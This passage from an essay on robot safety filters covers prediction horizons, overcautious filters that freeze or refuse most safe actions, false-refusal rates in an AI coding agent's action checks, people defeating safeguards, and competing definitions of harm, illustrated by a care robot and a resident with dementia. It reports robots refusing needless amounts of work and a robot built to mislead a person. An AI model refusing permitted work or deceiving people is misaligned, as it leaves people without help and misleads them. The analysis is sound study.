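The consequence engine tests each action as if the robot would stick to it for the whole simulation. The longer the simulation runs, the more chances another robot has to come too close. Suppose the robot has nine actions, and each carries a 5 per cent chance per second that another robot comes too close. Over 10 seconds, each action has a 60 per cent chance of staying clear. If the actions are independent, the engine rejects all nine only about once in 3,700 cycles. Over a minute, each action has less than a 5 per cent chance of staying clear, and the engine rejects all nine about 65 per cent of the time.

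*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* describes the extreme case. A robot that simulated infinitely far ahead would almost certainly find danger at the end of every action, so it would be unable to act.

Blum's remedy was to adjust the simulation time for each action, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. Suppose the simulator predicts that an action will bring another robot too close after 11 seconds. A 15-second run includes this danger, so the engine shortens the next run by 20 per cent, to 12 seconds. That run includes it too, but the next one, at 9.6 seconds, does not, so the action becomes available. After a safe result, the engine lengthens the next run by 50 per cent, here to 14.4 seconds, and finds the danger again. Only a danger within the 7.5-second minimum is certain to count against the action. The e-puck travels at most 75 centimetres in that time, so it could still drive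 into a trap that takes longer to close.

The paper also suggests discounting, which would shrink the penalty for dangers further in the future. If the corridor penalty of 100 times the best progress score halved with every second, a danger seven seconds away would carry a penalty of 100/2⁷, or about 0.8 times the best score, and good progress could outweigh it.

That would get a paralysed robot moving, but it could also prevent the robot from rescuing the person at the hole. Suppose she is nine seconds from the edge and the robot needs eight seconds to reach her path. The penalty for her fall is now only about 0.2, so the robot continues its errand until the fall is close enough to change its decision, and by then it is too late to reach her. A distant danger deserves less weight if the prediction is unreliable or the robot can still change course later, but neither is true here. A predictive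 filter tests the second condition directly by checking whether an escape would remain after the next step.

The best horizon also depends on who is moving. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) tested a simulated robot among recorded pedestrians. With forecasts of 1.6 seconds, the robot never reached its goal. With 3.2 seconds, it turned aside early and set off again as soon as a pedestrian had crossed. With 4.8 seconds, it took a long detour and kept much further from the pedestrians.

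### Guarding against everything at once

Shields and robust filters assume the worst about whatever they can't control. Seo and Bajcsy build this into the safety value of a state *s* by also taking the worst disturbance:

*V*(*s*) = max over policies of (min over disturbances of the smallest margin).

Adding a disturbance to the list can lower this value but never raise it, so the safe set, where *V*(*s*) is at least zero, either stays the same or shrinks. It can shrink abruptly, as when doubling the limit for the pushed car raised refusals from 2 to 73 per cent of safe positions.

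The further ahead a robot's check looks, the more places a nearby person could be. Suppose a robot 50 centimetres wide is driving down a corridor 3 metres wide towards a person in the middle. She is 40 centimetres wide and may drift sideways at up to 30 centimetres per second. If the robot will reach her in two seconds, at least 70 centimetres of floor will be clear on each side, which is enough for it to pass. If it will reach her in three seconds, only 40 centimetres on each side is certain to be clear, so the check refuses both sides. But wherever she goes, one side will have at least 1.3 metres free, so a robot that waited to see which side was clear would get through.

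Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a thesis from the California Institute of Technology, points out that a usable path typically exists even when the planner rejects every path. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot with perfect forecasts of each pedestrian can still freeze if its planner ignores that people in a crowd make room for one another and would make room for the robot too.

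A robot can also be too cautious without freezing. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which robots did not stop completely until crowd density reached 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which performance was already three times worse at some density between 0.2 and 0.55.

Fixed safety margins have a similar threshold. Blum's robot could keep its distance from all the other robots while the gaps between them were wide enough, but if the margin was too large, it had no way through. In a preliminary test, the threshold for his corridor was about 20 centimetres.

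Designers can give the robot back some freedom by matching the safety margin to its actual uncertainty. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) include the uncertainty of the robot's position estimate in the safety calculation, so the forbidden region grows when the estimate is poor and shrinks when it improves. In simulation, their filter nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred with a filter that treated every estimate as exact, and it was less cautious than equally safe filters that simply added padding.

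### When safe and dangerous scenes look the same

A latent safety filter has to treat a safe scene and a dangerous one alike if its encoder gives them the same numbers. If the filter is set to miss few hazards, it will refuse both.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how cautious a filter has to be because of the encoder. They took recorded transitions, each with a latent state, an action and a label marking the action as safe or as a hazard. Because two transitions rarely have exactly the same latent state, they grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. They defined the *overlap* as the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell containing at least one hazard.

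Here is a small example with 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 14 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 20 + 10)/100, or 60 per cent.

The overlap is the share of safe transitions that fall in cells containing at least one recorded hazard. Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share to catch every recorded hazard. It has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, and so it also refuses all the safe transitions in those cells. A filter that refuses only those cells refuses exactly this share.

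In the example, a filter that misses no hazards must refuse 30 safe transitions because of the single hazard in cell B. A filter allowed to miss one hazard in 20 could accept cell B and refuse only 30 per cent of safe transitions. A better encoder might split cell B into one cell with 29 safe transitions and another with one safe transition and the hazard. The overlap would then be 31 per cent, and the filter would miss no hazards.

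Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball to a goal past a block that appeared in a random place. The ball's own position and speed were available directly, but the block was visible only in the camera images. The filter checked five pushes at a time, and braked the ball if it refused them. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking afterwards. The encoders worked as follows:

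- The planner's encoder came from a world model trained without safety labels. A classifier then learned to recognise hazards from its output.
- The jointly trained encoder came from the same kind of world model, which also had to predict the safety labels during training.
- The separate encoder learned from the safety labels alone and sat beside the unchanged world model.

They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2 per cent of hazards:

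| | Planner's encoder | Jointly trained | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Trips to reachable goals that stalled | 61% | 68% | 22% |
| All trips ending in a contact | 4% | 1% | 7% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all trips ended in a contact. The separate encoder therefore prevented most contacts without reducing the number of goals reached, but it allowed more wall contacts than the other two.

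The planner's encoder had discarded information about the block. To show this, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's encoder made the same decision about both scenes in every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. A stricter threshold would turn some acceptances into refusals, but no threshold could separate the two scenes in a pair. The filter still met its 2 per cent target because that figure is an average over all hazards, most of which evidently involved walls.

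The overlap depends on the size of the cells. For the separate encoder, it was 52 to 54 per cent with half as many latent cells and 37 per cent with twice as many. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. The overlap can therefore rank encoders at the same resolution, but it doesn't predict how much a working filter will refuse. The trained filters could make different decisions within a cell, which is partly why the one on the planner's encoder refused 30 per cent of safe actions rather than 96.

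The same kind of classifier refused 26 per cent of safe actions when it received the exact positions of the ball and the block, more than it refused with the separate encoder, so the refusal rate depends on more than the information the classifier receives. The experiment covers only one maze and one world model, and the calibration used random actions instead of those a planner would choose.

### A hundred refusals for one catch

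Most of a check's refusals can be mistaken even if it rarely refuses a safe action, because harmful actions are usually rare. Suppose one proposed action in 10,000 is harmful, and a check refuses every harmful action but also 1 per cent of the safe ones. Out of a million actions, it would refuse all 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so only about 1 per cent of its refusals would stop a harmful action.

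Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a check on a programming agent. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage re-examines the flagged ones. On 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

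At the assumed rate of one harmful action in 10,000, the first stage alone would block about 910 safe actions for each harmful one it caught. The two stages together would block about 48. For every million actions, adding the second stage would prevent about 81,000 false refusals but let about 10 more harmful actions through.

### Help that stops halfway

For that programming agent, a false refusal usually means one retry. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks a person.

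When a care robot refuses an action, the person who needs help may have to wait for it to try again. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) describes a robot that feeds people and makes an emergency stop if the contact force exceeds a limit. The rule is sensible, but if the force reading is wrong, the person goes without the next bite until somebody restarts the robot. A false stop would matter more if a robot were helping someone out of a chair, because it could leave them half standing with nothing to hold.

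*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task, and resuming the task. A robot can reach a safe state in which the rest of the task is no longer possible. It also has to check the scene again before continuing its old plan, because a person nearby may have moved. A designer who counts only safety violations won't see whether the robot can recover and resume its task.

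A check that sometimes refuses too much can still let people use a machine they might otherwise be denied. How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013), in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*, note that these adults may not be allowed to use a powered wheelchair because of safety concerns. Their add-on system stops the chair before it hits an obstacle and gives spoken directions round it. Some of those stops may be unnecessary, but some users would otherwise have no powered wheelchair at all.

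### What people do with a cautious safeguard

There is good evidence that people bypass safeguards that get in their way. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey by Germany's accident insurers from 2020 to 2022. The 839 respondents, mostly workplace safety professionals, estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 27 per cent of machines, including 10 per cent where the safeguard was permanently out of action. People typically defeated a safeguard when it slowed a task or made it impossible, most often during troubleshooting.

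The type of safeguard also mattered. Of the respondents, 45 per cent said people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 15 per cent said so of devices such as light barriers, which generally hinder work less. These are estimates from people who chose to answer, and they concern industrial machines, not predictive checks. The pattern is still relevant because an overcautious filter also makes some tasks impossible.

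Others leave the safeguard on but stop paying attention to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. Most requests were probably harmless, so approving nearly all of them is not in itself a mistake. But when the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command in a study with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

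The automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to either factor.

Hospitals have had the same problem with alarms for years. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites a study in which 93 per cent of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a nurse described a patient whose blood pressure suddenly dropped while the alarm was silenced and a colleague had her back turned. The patient survived but recovered less well than hoped. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi*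 reports that researchers saw nurses move the new system's alarm thresholds or turn alarms off to reduce the beeping.

It is less clear how many hospital alarms are false. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study that classed 15 per cent as false and another in which only 17 per cent properly indicated a change in the patient or a fault in a machine.

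Designers sometimes weaken a safeguard before any operator can. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber had programmed its experimental self-driving car to delay emergency braking by one second. The company worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the car was supposed to verify the hazard while its human operator had a chance to take over.

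In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber's software then held off braking for one second in case the alarm was false. The operator had been looking down, and the car hit the woman at about 39 miles per hour. The delay was not the only cause, since the car had already lost more than four seconds to bad predictions, but it kept the car from braking in a real emergency.

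### When false refusals are worth accepting

A high rate of false refusals can still be the right choice. Suppose a needless refusal costs *C*, the harm would cost *H*, and the probability of harm is *p*. Refusing is better on average if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that the check should refuse whenever

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If an injury is 10,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the check should refuse any action with a risk of injury above about one in 10,000. The 100 false refusals per catch in the earlier calculation are worthwhile if the harm prevented is more than 100 times as bad as a false refusal.

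Irreversible harm makes *H* large. It also makes the two errors unequal in another way, because the system can gather more information and try again after a false refusal but not after a fatal mistake. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies this reasoning to a robot that works beside a patient during a breast scan. Its hazard table rates an unintended protective stop, which interrupts the work and may worry the patient, as low. It rates a failure to recognise a request to stop as high, because the robot keeps moving.

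This argument depends on *C* staying small. It holds when a robot pauses beside a patient who is sitting comfortably, but not when it pauses while somebody is falling. A stricter check can also refuse far more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues cut the permitted share of missed hazards from 2 to 0.2 per cent, the share of safe actions refused rose from 16 to 28 per cent for the filter with the separate encoder, and from 30 to 67 per cent with the planner's encoder. Similarly, the most cautious settings of Bengio's guardrail rejected nearly every lever in the slot-machine game.

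The argument also depends on people leaving the check switched on. If a strict check catches 99 per cent of hazards but 30 per cent of operators disable it, it prevents about 69 per cent of hazards. If a milder check catches 90 per cent and only 5 per cent of operators disable it, it prevents about 86 per cent.

Designers can avoid some of this trade-off by being strict only where the harm is permanent. Anthropic lets its agent edit files inside a project without a separate check, since version control can restore them, but never lets the automatic check approve sending secrets to an outside service. A care robot could move freely while nobody is within reach and apply its strictest limits only when it touches someone. Somebody still has to choose *C* and *H*, and a patient left waiting for help may weigh a needless stop more heavily than the manufacturer does.

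## Who decides what counts as harm

The values of *C* and *H* are judgements about how bad an outcome is, and someone had to make a similar judgement for every check described so far. Winfield chose the scores of 0, 4 and 10 for the hole scene. In the corridor, Blum's team counted a robot as in danger when another came within 0.22 metres, although being that close does no harm in itself. For a shield, an engineer writes a formula such as **G** ¬collision.

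People also decide what counts as harm for a latent safety filter, even though it has no written rule. Designers train it on recordings in which each image is labelled as failure or no failure. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this definition of failure normally stays fixed once the robot is in use. If the labels mark spilled sweets as a failure but not a torn bag, the filter will let the robot tear the bag.

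Even perfect predictions of the bump and the fall would not supply these judgements.

### One line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield tested how much a robot's conduct depends on this part of the design. They imagined a woman playing a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Her robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision and points out the right cup.

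In the laboratory, two NAO humanoids played a version of the game in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One stood in for the woman and the other was her assistant. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. One button counted as a win and the other as a loss. Only the assistant knew which was which when the "woman" set off towards one of them.

About once a second, the assistant considered five actions. It could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. It worked out where the woman was going from the direction she was moving, then predicted where both of them would end up after each action. It assumed that she would go wherever it pointed.

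The assistant then gave each predicted outcome a value for the woman, *q_h*, and a value for itself, *q_e*. Each value depended on the final distance *d*, in metres, from the losing button:

*q* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))).

A player on the losing button gets 0.08, and a player a metre away from it gets more than 0.99. The last step turned the two values into one score, and Vanderelst and Winfield changed only this line between the three versions of the robot:

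| Version | Score | If she heads for the losing button | If she heads for the winning button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q_h* | It points to the winning one | It does nothing |
| Competitive | *q_e* | It goes to the winning button itself | It goes to the winning button itself |
| Aggressive | −*q_h* | It does nothing | It points to the losing one |

The aggressive robot gained nothing by making her lose. The minus sign simply made her worst outcome its best one.

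All three versions of the robot made their predictions in the same way, so good predictions do not make a robot helpful. They can even make a hostile robot more effective, because the aggressive version could mislead the woman only by correctly predicting that she would follow its advice. Formal verification might not reveal the problem either. Dennis and colleagues proved that an engine follows its priorities, and a similar proof could succeed for an engine whose priority is to make the woman lose.

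The experiment was a simple demonstration, and the stand-in always trusted the assistant. A real player might stop listening after losing twice. Keeping the values in one line lets an inspector find and read them. A neural network that learned all its behaviour by trial and error may have no such line to check.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical safeguard that would make a robot authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and stop working if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker. The check would also confirm only that the rules were the registered ones, not that they were good. Disabling a robot could hurt someone who was leaning on it. They concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent unethical robots, and called for regulation and legislation that hold people responsible for what their robots do. At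 the time, they knew of no binding code of conduct for robotics, although existing laws on weapons and product liability covered some cases.

### Worse than what?

A law against causing harm needs a definition of harm, and philosophers have struggled to give one. Ben Bradley called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with more coherent ones. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) developed the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues later outlined in their appendix. Under one choice of default, that definition made the rescue at the hole compulsory.

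That definition requires the outcome to be worse than a default, and the action to have caused that outcome rather than a better one. Under a simpler definition, an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. Beckers and colleagues show why that fails with the example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake. Rebels were about to attack the camp and would have killed everyone in it. By the simpler definition, the drone harmed nobody, because the refugees would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues instead use a definition of causation that can hold some facts fixed. The rebels killed no one, because the drone got there first. If we hold fixed that the rebels killed no one and remove the bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths.

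The simpler definition also counts every withheld favour as harm, which is why the new one includes a default. Suppose a diner doesn't tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the natural default is a tip, so the diner has harmed him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, so the diner has done no harm. The facts and the waiter's preferences could be the same in both cases. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing a default, and they consider this flexibility an advantage. They suggest, for example, that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may be disagreeing about the default.

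The list of alternatives matters here, as it did with the loudspeaker at the hole. In another of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead. The manufacturer allows drivers 10 seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert its driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, though less badly than if the car had hit the vehicle. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that with a warning he could have swerved round the vehicle unhurt. If the model includes a warning as a third option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The disagreement is therefore about which options to include, which the definition does not settle.

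In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson measure harm by comparing an action with a default action instead of a default utility. For a doctor, the default action might be to give no treatment. Beckers and colleagues object that, with that default, a hospital that turned every patient away would harm nobody. However, Richens and colleagues show that, in simple settings, Beckers and colleagues' definition amounts to applying the default-action measure with every possible default action and then adding a cut-off.

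To compare actions, a robot also needs to know how much harm each one does. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three authors as the causal definition, measures it as

min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*),

where *u* is the utility for the person affected, *d* is the default utility, *o* is the actual outcome and *o*′ is the better outcome that an alternative would have produced. If several alternatives qualify, the largest result counts, and a negative result counts as zero. When the outcome is uncertain, the simplest method is to average the harm over the possible cases.

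### A resident who wants to stand

Suppose a care home robot looks after a resident with dementia who wants to get up from her chair. She has a 5 per cent chance of falling if the robot lets her get up, and a 1 per cent chance if it blocks her, because she may slip while trying to get past it.

If a fall has a utility of 0 and standing safely has a utility of 100, the designers must decide whether keeping her in the chair against her will lowers the utility of sitting there safely. That utility is 100 if they leave out restraint and loss of dignity, and 90 if they count these as a tenth as bad as a fall. They must also choose whether the default is that she stays seated, with whatever utility that has, or that she does as she chooses, with a utility of 100.

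These are the average harms, in points, along with the action that does less harm:

| Default | Restraint costs nothing | Restraint costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| She stays seated | Stand 5, block 1: block her | Stand 4.5, block 0.9: block her |
| She does as she chooses | Stand 5, block 1: block her | Stand 4.5, block 10.9: let her stand |

The figure of 10.9 has two parts. In 99 per cent of cases, the robot keeps her safely in the chair, which is 10 points below the default and adds 9.9. In the other 1 per cent she falls, which adds 1. If the robot lets her stand, she falls in 5 per cent of cases. Each fall counts as 90 points of harm because the best alternative was to keep her in the chair.

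The robot lets her stand only if the designers both assign a penalty to restraint and take her own choice as the default. If the default is that she stays seated, the penalty has no effect, because holding her in her chair leaves her no worse off than the default. If the default is her own choice, the robot lets her stand once the penalty exceeds about 4 points. Reasonable people could set the penalty above or below that, because some falls break a hip and others only cause a bruise.

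Giving the robot a better option doesn't necessarily change what it does. Suppose it can also offer her an arm, which lets her stand with a 2 per cent chance of a fall. Offering an arm is the best action in the bottom right-hand cell, where it does 2 points of harm. In the other three cells the robot still blocks her, because blocking carries only a 1 per cent risk of a fall and those cells count nothing else.

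Comparing the robot's action with doing nothing gives yet another result. ARIA's original sample specification allowed less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Blocking the resident gives her a 1 per cent chance of falling, and in most of the cases where she falls, she would have stood up safely if left alone. The specification therefore forbids blocking her, even if restraint itself isn't counted as a harm, and even though her chance of falling is 5 per cent if she is left alone. Ammann's 2026 thesis still gives a limit on harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual" as an example of a specification.

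### What the care-robot standard covers

Designers might look for the answer in a safety standard. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), or ISO 13482, covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. It includes physical contact between robots and people, but excludes medical devices, industrial robots, toys, military robots and anything faster than 20 kilometres per hour. A robot that helps the resident to stand could therefore fall under the standard, unless it counts as a medical device.

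The headings of its safety requirements include hazards from a robot's motion, from stress and posture, from contact with moving parts, and from incorrect autonomous decisions. None mentions dignity, consent or restraint. A manufacturer working through them would consider the resident's falls and how hard the robot blocks her, but might never ask whether she minds being blocked.

The standard requires manufacturers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, but that level was hard to define for collisions. ISO noted that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed in 2014. It added that future editions might include more figures for groups such as children, elderly people and pregnant women.

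By mid-2026, a second edition of the ISO standard had reached the final draft stage, with its scope extended to service robots in personal and commercial use. The technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticised the draft in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) for setting no limits, proposing no test methods and having no means of enforcement. Governments normally handle enforcement, but the lack of limits is a more serious gap because two manufacturers could assess the same block, reach different conclusions and both consider it acceptable.

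### Five candidates, and their interests

Designers decide what counts as harm when nobody else does. They know what the robot can measure, but they may leave out harms it can't. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that simulating actions, as consequence engines do, can predict physical safety but is not effective for establishing risks to free will and autonomy. A manufacturer may also have a financial reason to ignore the harm of restraining someone if families are more likely to sue over a fall.

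Designers can ask ethicists for help. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a system that learns a rule for comparing actions from ethicists' judgements about sample cases. In one version, a simulated care robot weighed features including minimising harm, respecting autonomy and preventing immobility, all of which matter to the resident. This makes designers less likely to overlook the resident's wishes, but someone still has to choose the ethicists and the features. Bremner and colleagues call the choice of ethical rules an open problem. They gave their own robot Asimov's laws because the laws are familiar and simple, not because they thought the laws were a workable code.

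The resident has the strongest claim, since she bears the risk and the restraint. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a home robot might check that a smoker knows the dangers and then let him smoke. The same approach would suit a resident who understands that she may fall. A resident with dementia may understand the risk in the morning but not at night, or want something now that she would once have refused. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's utilities, but they allow exceptions. For example, they might use the parent's utilities to judge whether refusing a child ice cream is harmful.

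Relatives and carers know a resident's habits and can speak for her when she cannot, but they also have their own interests. A robot that keeps residents in their chairs makes a night shift easier, and a carer may be blamed if a resident falls but not if the resident sits all evening.

Regulators can set minimum standards for every care home, such as a limit on force or a duty to record each restraint. They are less likely to be swayed by one home's staffing problems, but they can't know what standing up means to a particular resident.

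The remaining candidate is the public. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally set the limits on risk through public deliberation. Society could, for example, limit the number of accidents of each severity per year. They expect written specifications to make democratic oversight easier, but this works only if a specification is detailed enough to dispute. Their own household-robot example requires that "no harm comes to humans", which both sides of the argument about the resident could accept.

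Ammann says more about how people might choose together. She wants methods that let diverse groups deliberate over acceptable risks, and mathematical bargaining methods that combine their preferences even when information about those preferences is incomplete. Software could help people put their goals into words and show them awkward cases before they commit. She wants specifications to come defensibly close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection. ARIA treats this as a subject for research, and no method is yet known to achieve it.

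The robot's decision can depend on how people's views are combined. Suppose the resident rates the harm of being blocked at 20 points, her daughter rates it at 2, and the manager of the home rates it at 1. The average is about 7.7, above the 4-point threshold, so the robot lets her stand. The median is 2, so the robot blocks her. A vote would also block her, two to one.

Adding up harm can also hide who suffers it. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that both harm 1,000 of 100,000 people by one unit each. Most people would object more strongly if all 1,000 came from one poor minority than if the policy picked them at random. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when the average harm to a listed group is well above the average for everyone. The penalty protects only the groups that somebody thought to list. In the care home, residents with dementia would be an obvious group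 to include, because they would suffer most of the restraint.

### A limit that the user can set

Designers can leave part of the decision to the robot's user. AnySafe is a filter that lets a user forbid an outcome by showing the robot a picture of it. During training, Agrawal and colleagues treat any image in the robot's data as a possible forbidden outcome, so the user can change the rule without retraining the filter. For example, a robot sweeping clutter off a table might have to keep it out of one area today and push it into the same area tomorrow.

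The user's idea of failure also affects how cautious the filter is. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate it on pairs of images, labeled by whether the two should count as the same kind of failure. They can then make the robot stay further from the forbidden outcome by changing one threshold. They tested the filter on a simulated car and on a real arm that swept objects. It performed about as well on any given constraint as a filter trained for that constraint alone.

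Designers still have some control, because they train the part of the system that detects whether two scenes are similar. If that part responds to where objects are but not to whether they are broken, a user who shows the robot a broken cup may teach it only to avoid the spot where the cup was.

Some harms don't show up in a picture. A photograph of the resident in her chair looks the same whether she wants to sit there or the robot has just stopped her from getting up. It also matters who counts as the user. If the night manager controls the settings, an adjustable limit gives the resident no more say than a fixed one.

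### What any definition leaves out

Listing more harms would not solve the problem. Suppose the care home adds restraint to its specification, and the robot now lets the resident stand but reports every attempt to her family. She may consider that a harm too, but nobody thought to include it. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept in the outside world, such as harm, is necessarily incomplete.

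Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. On the Alignment Forum page for their paper, a critic argued that writing an adequate safety specification would be about as hard as specifying everything that people value. Someone replied that this was largely true for very capable general-purpose chatbots, but that great economic benefits don't require them, and people could instead agree on specifications for narrow uses. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, another critic asked how anyone would write a rule against exploiting human psychology. Such a rule would be hard to write because the same sentence can inform one reader and manipulate another.

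An incomplete specification can still exclude some terrible outcomes. People can agree, without a theory of harm, that a DNA synthesiser should not make smallpox. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest computers that provably refuse a login without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Engineers can define what each of these rules covers, but the rules leave most questions about harm open.

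The same approach works in the care home. The resident, her daughter and the manager could probably all accept that the robot must never press on her with more than a certain force, must never lock her in, and must call for help if she is on the floor. Young recommends limits that hold whatever the software does. A motor too weak to pin her down would be one such limit, and it would protect her even if somebody reversed the sign of her score.

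However, a robot could follow all three rules and still step in front of her chair every time she tried to get up. The rules prohibit the worst things the robot could do to her, but someone still has to decide whether it should let her stand.
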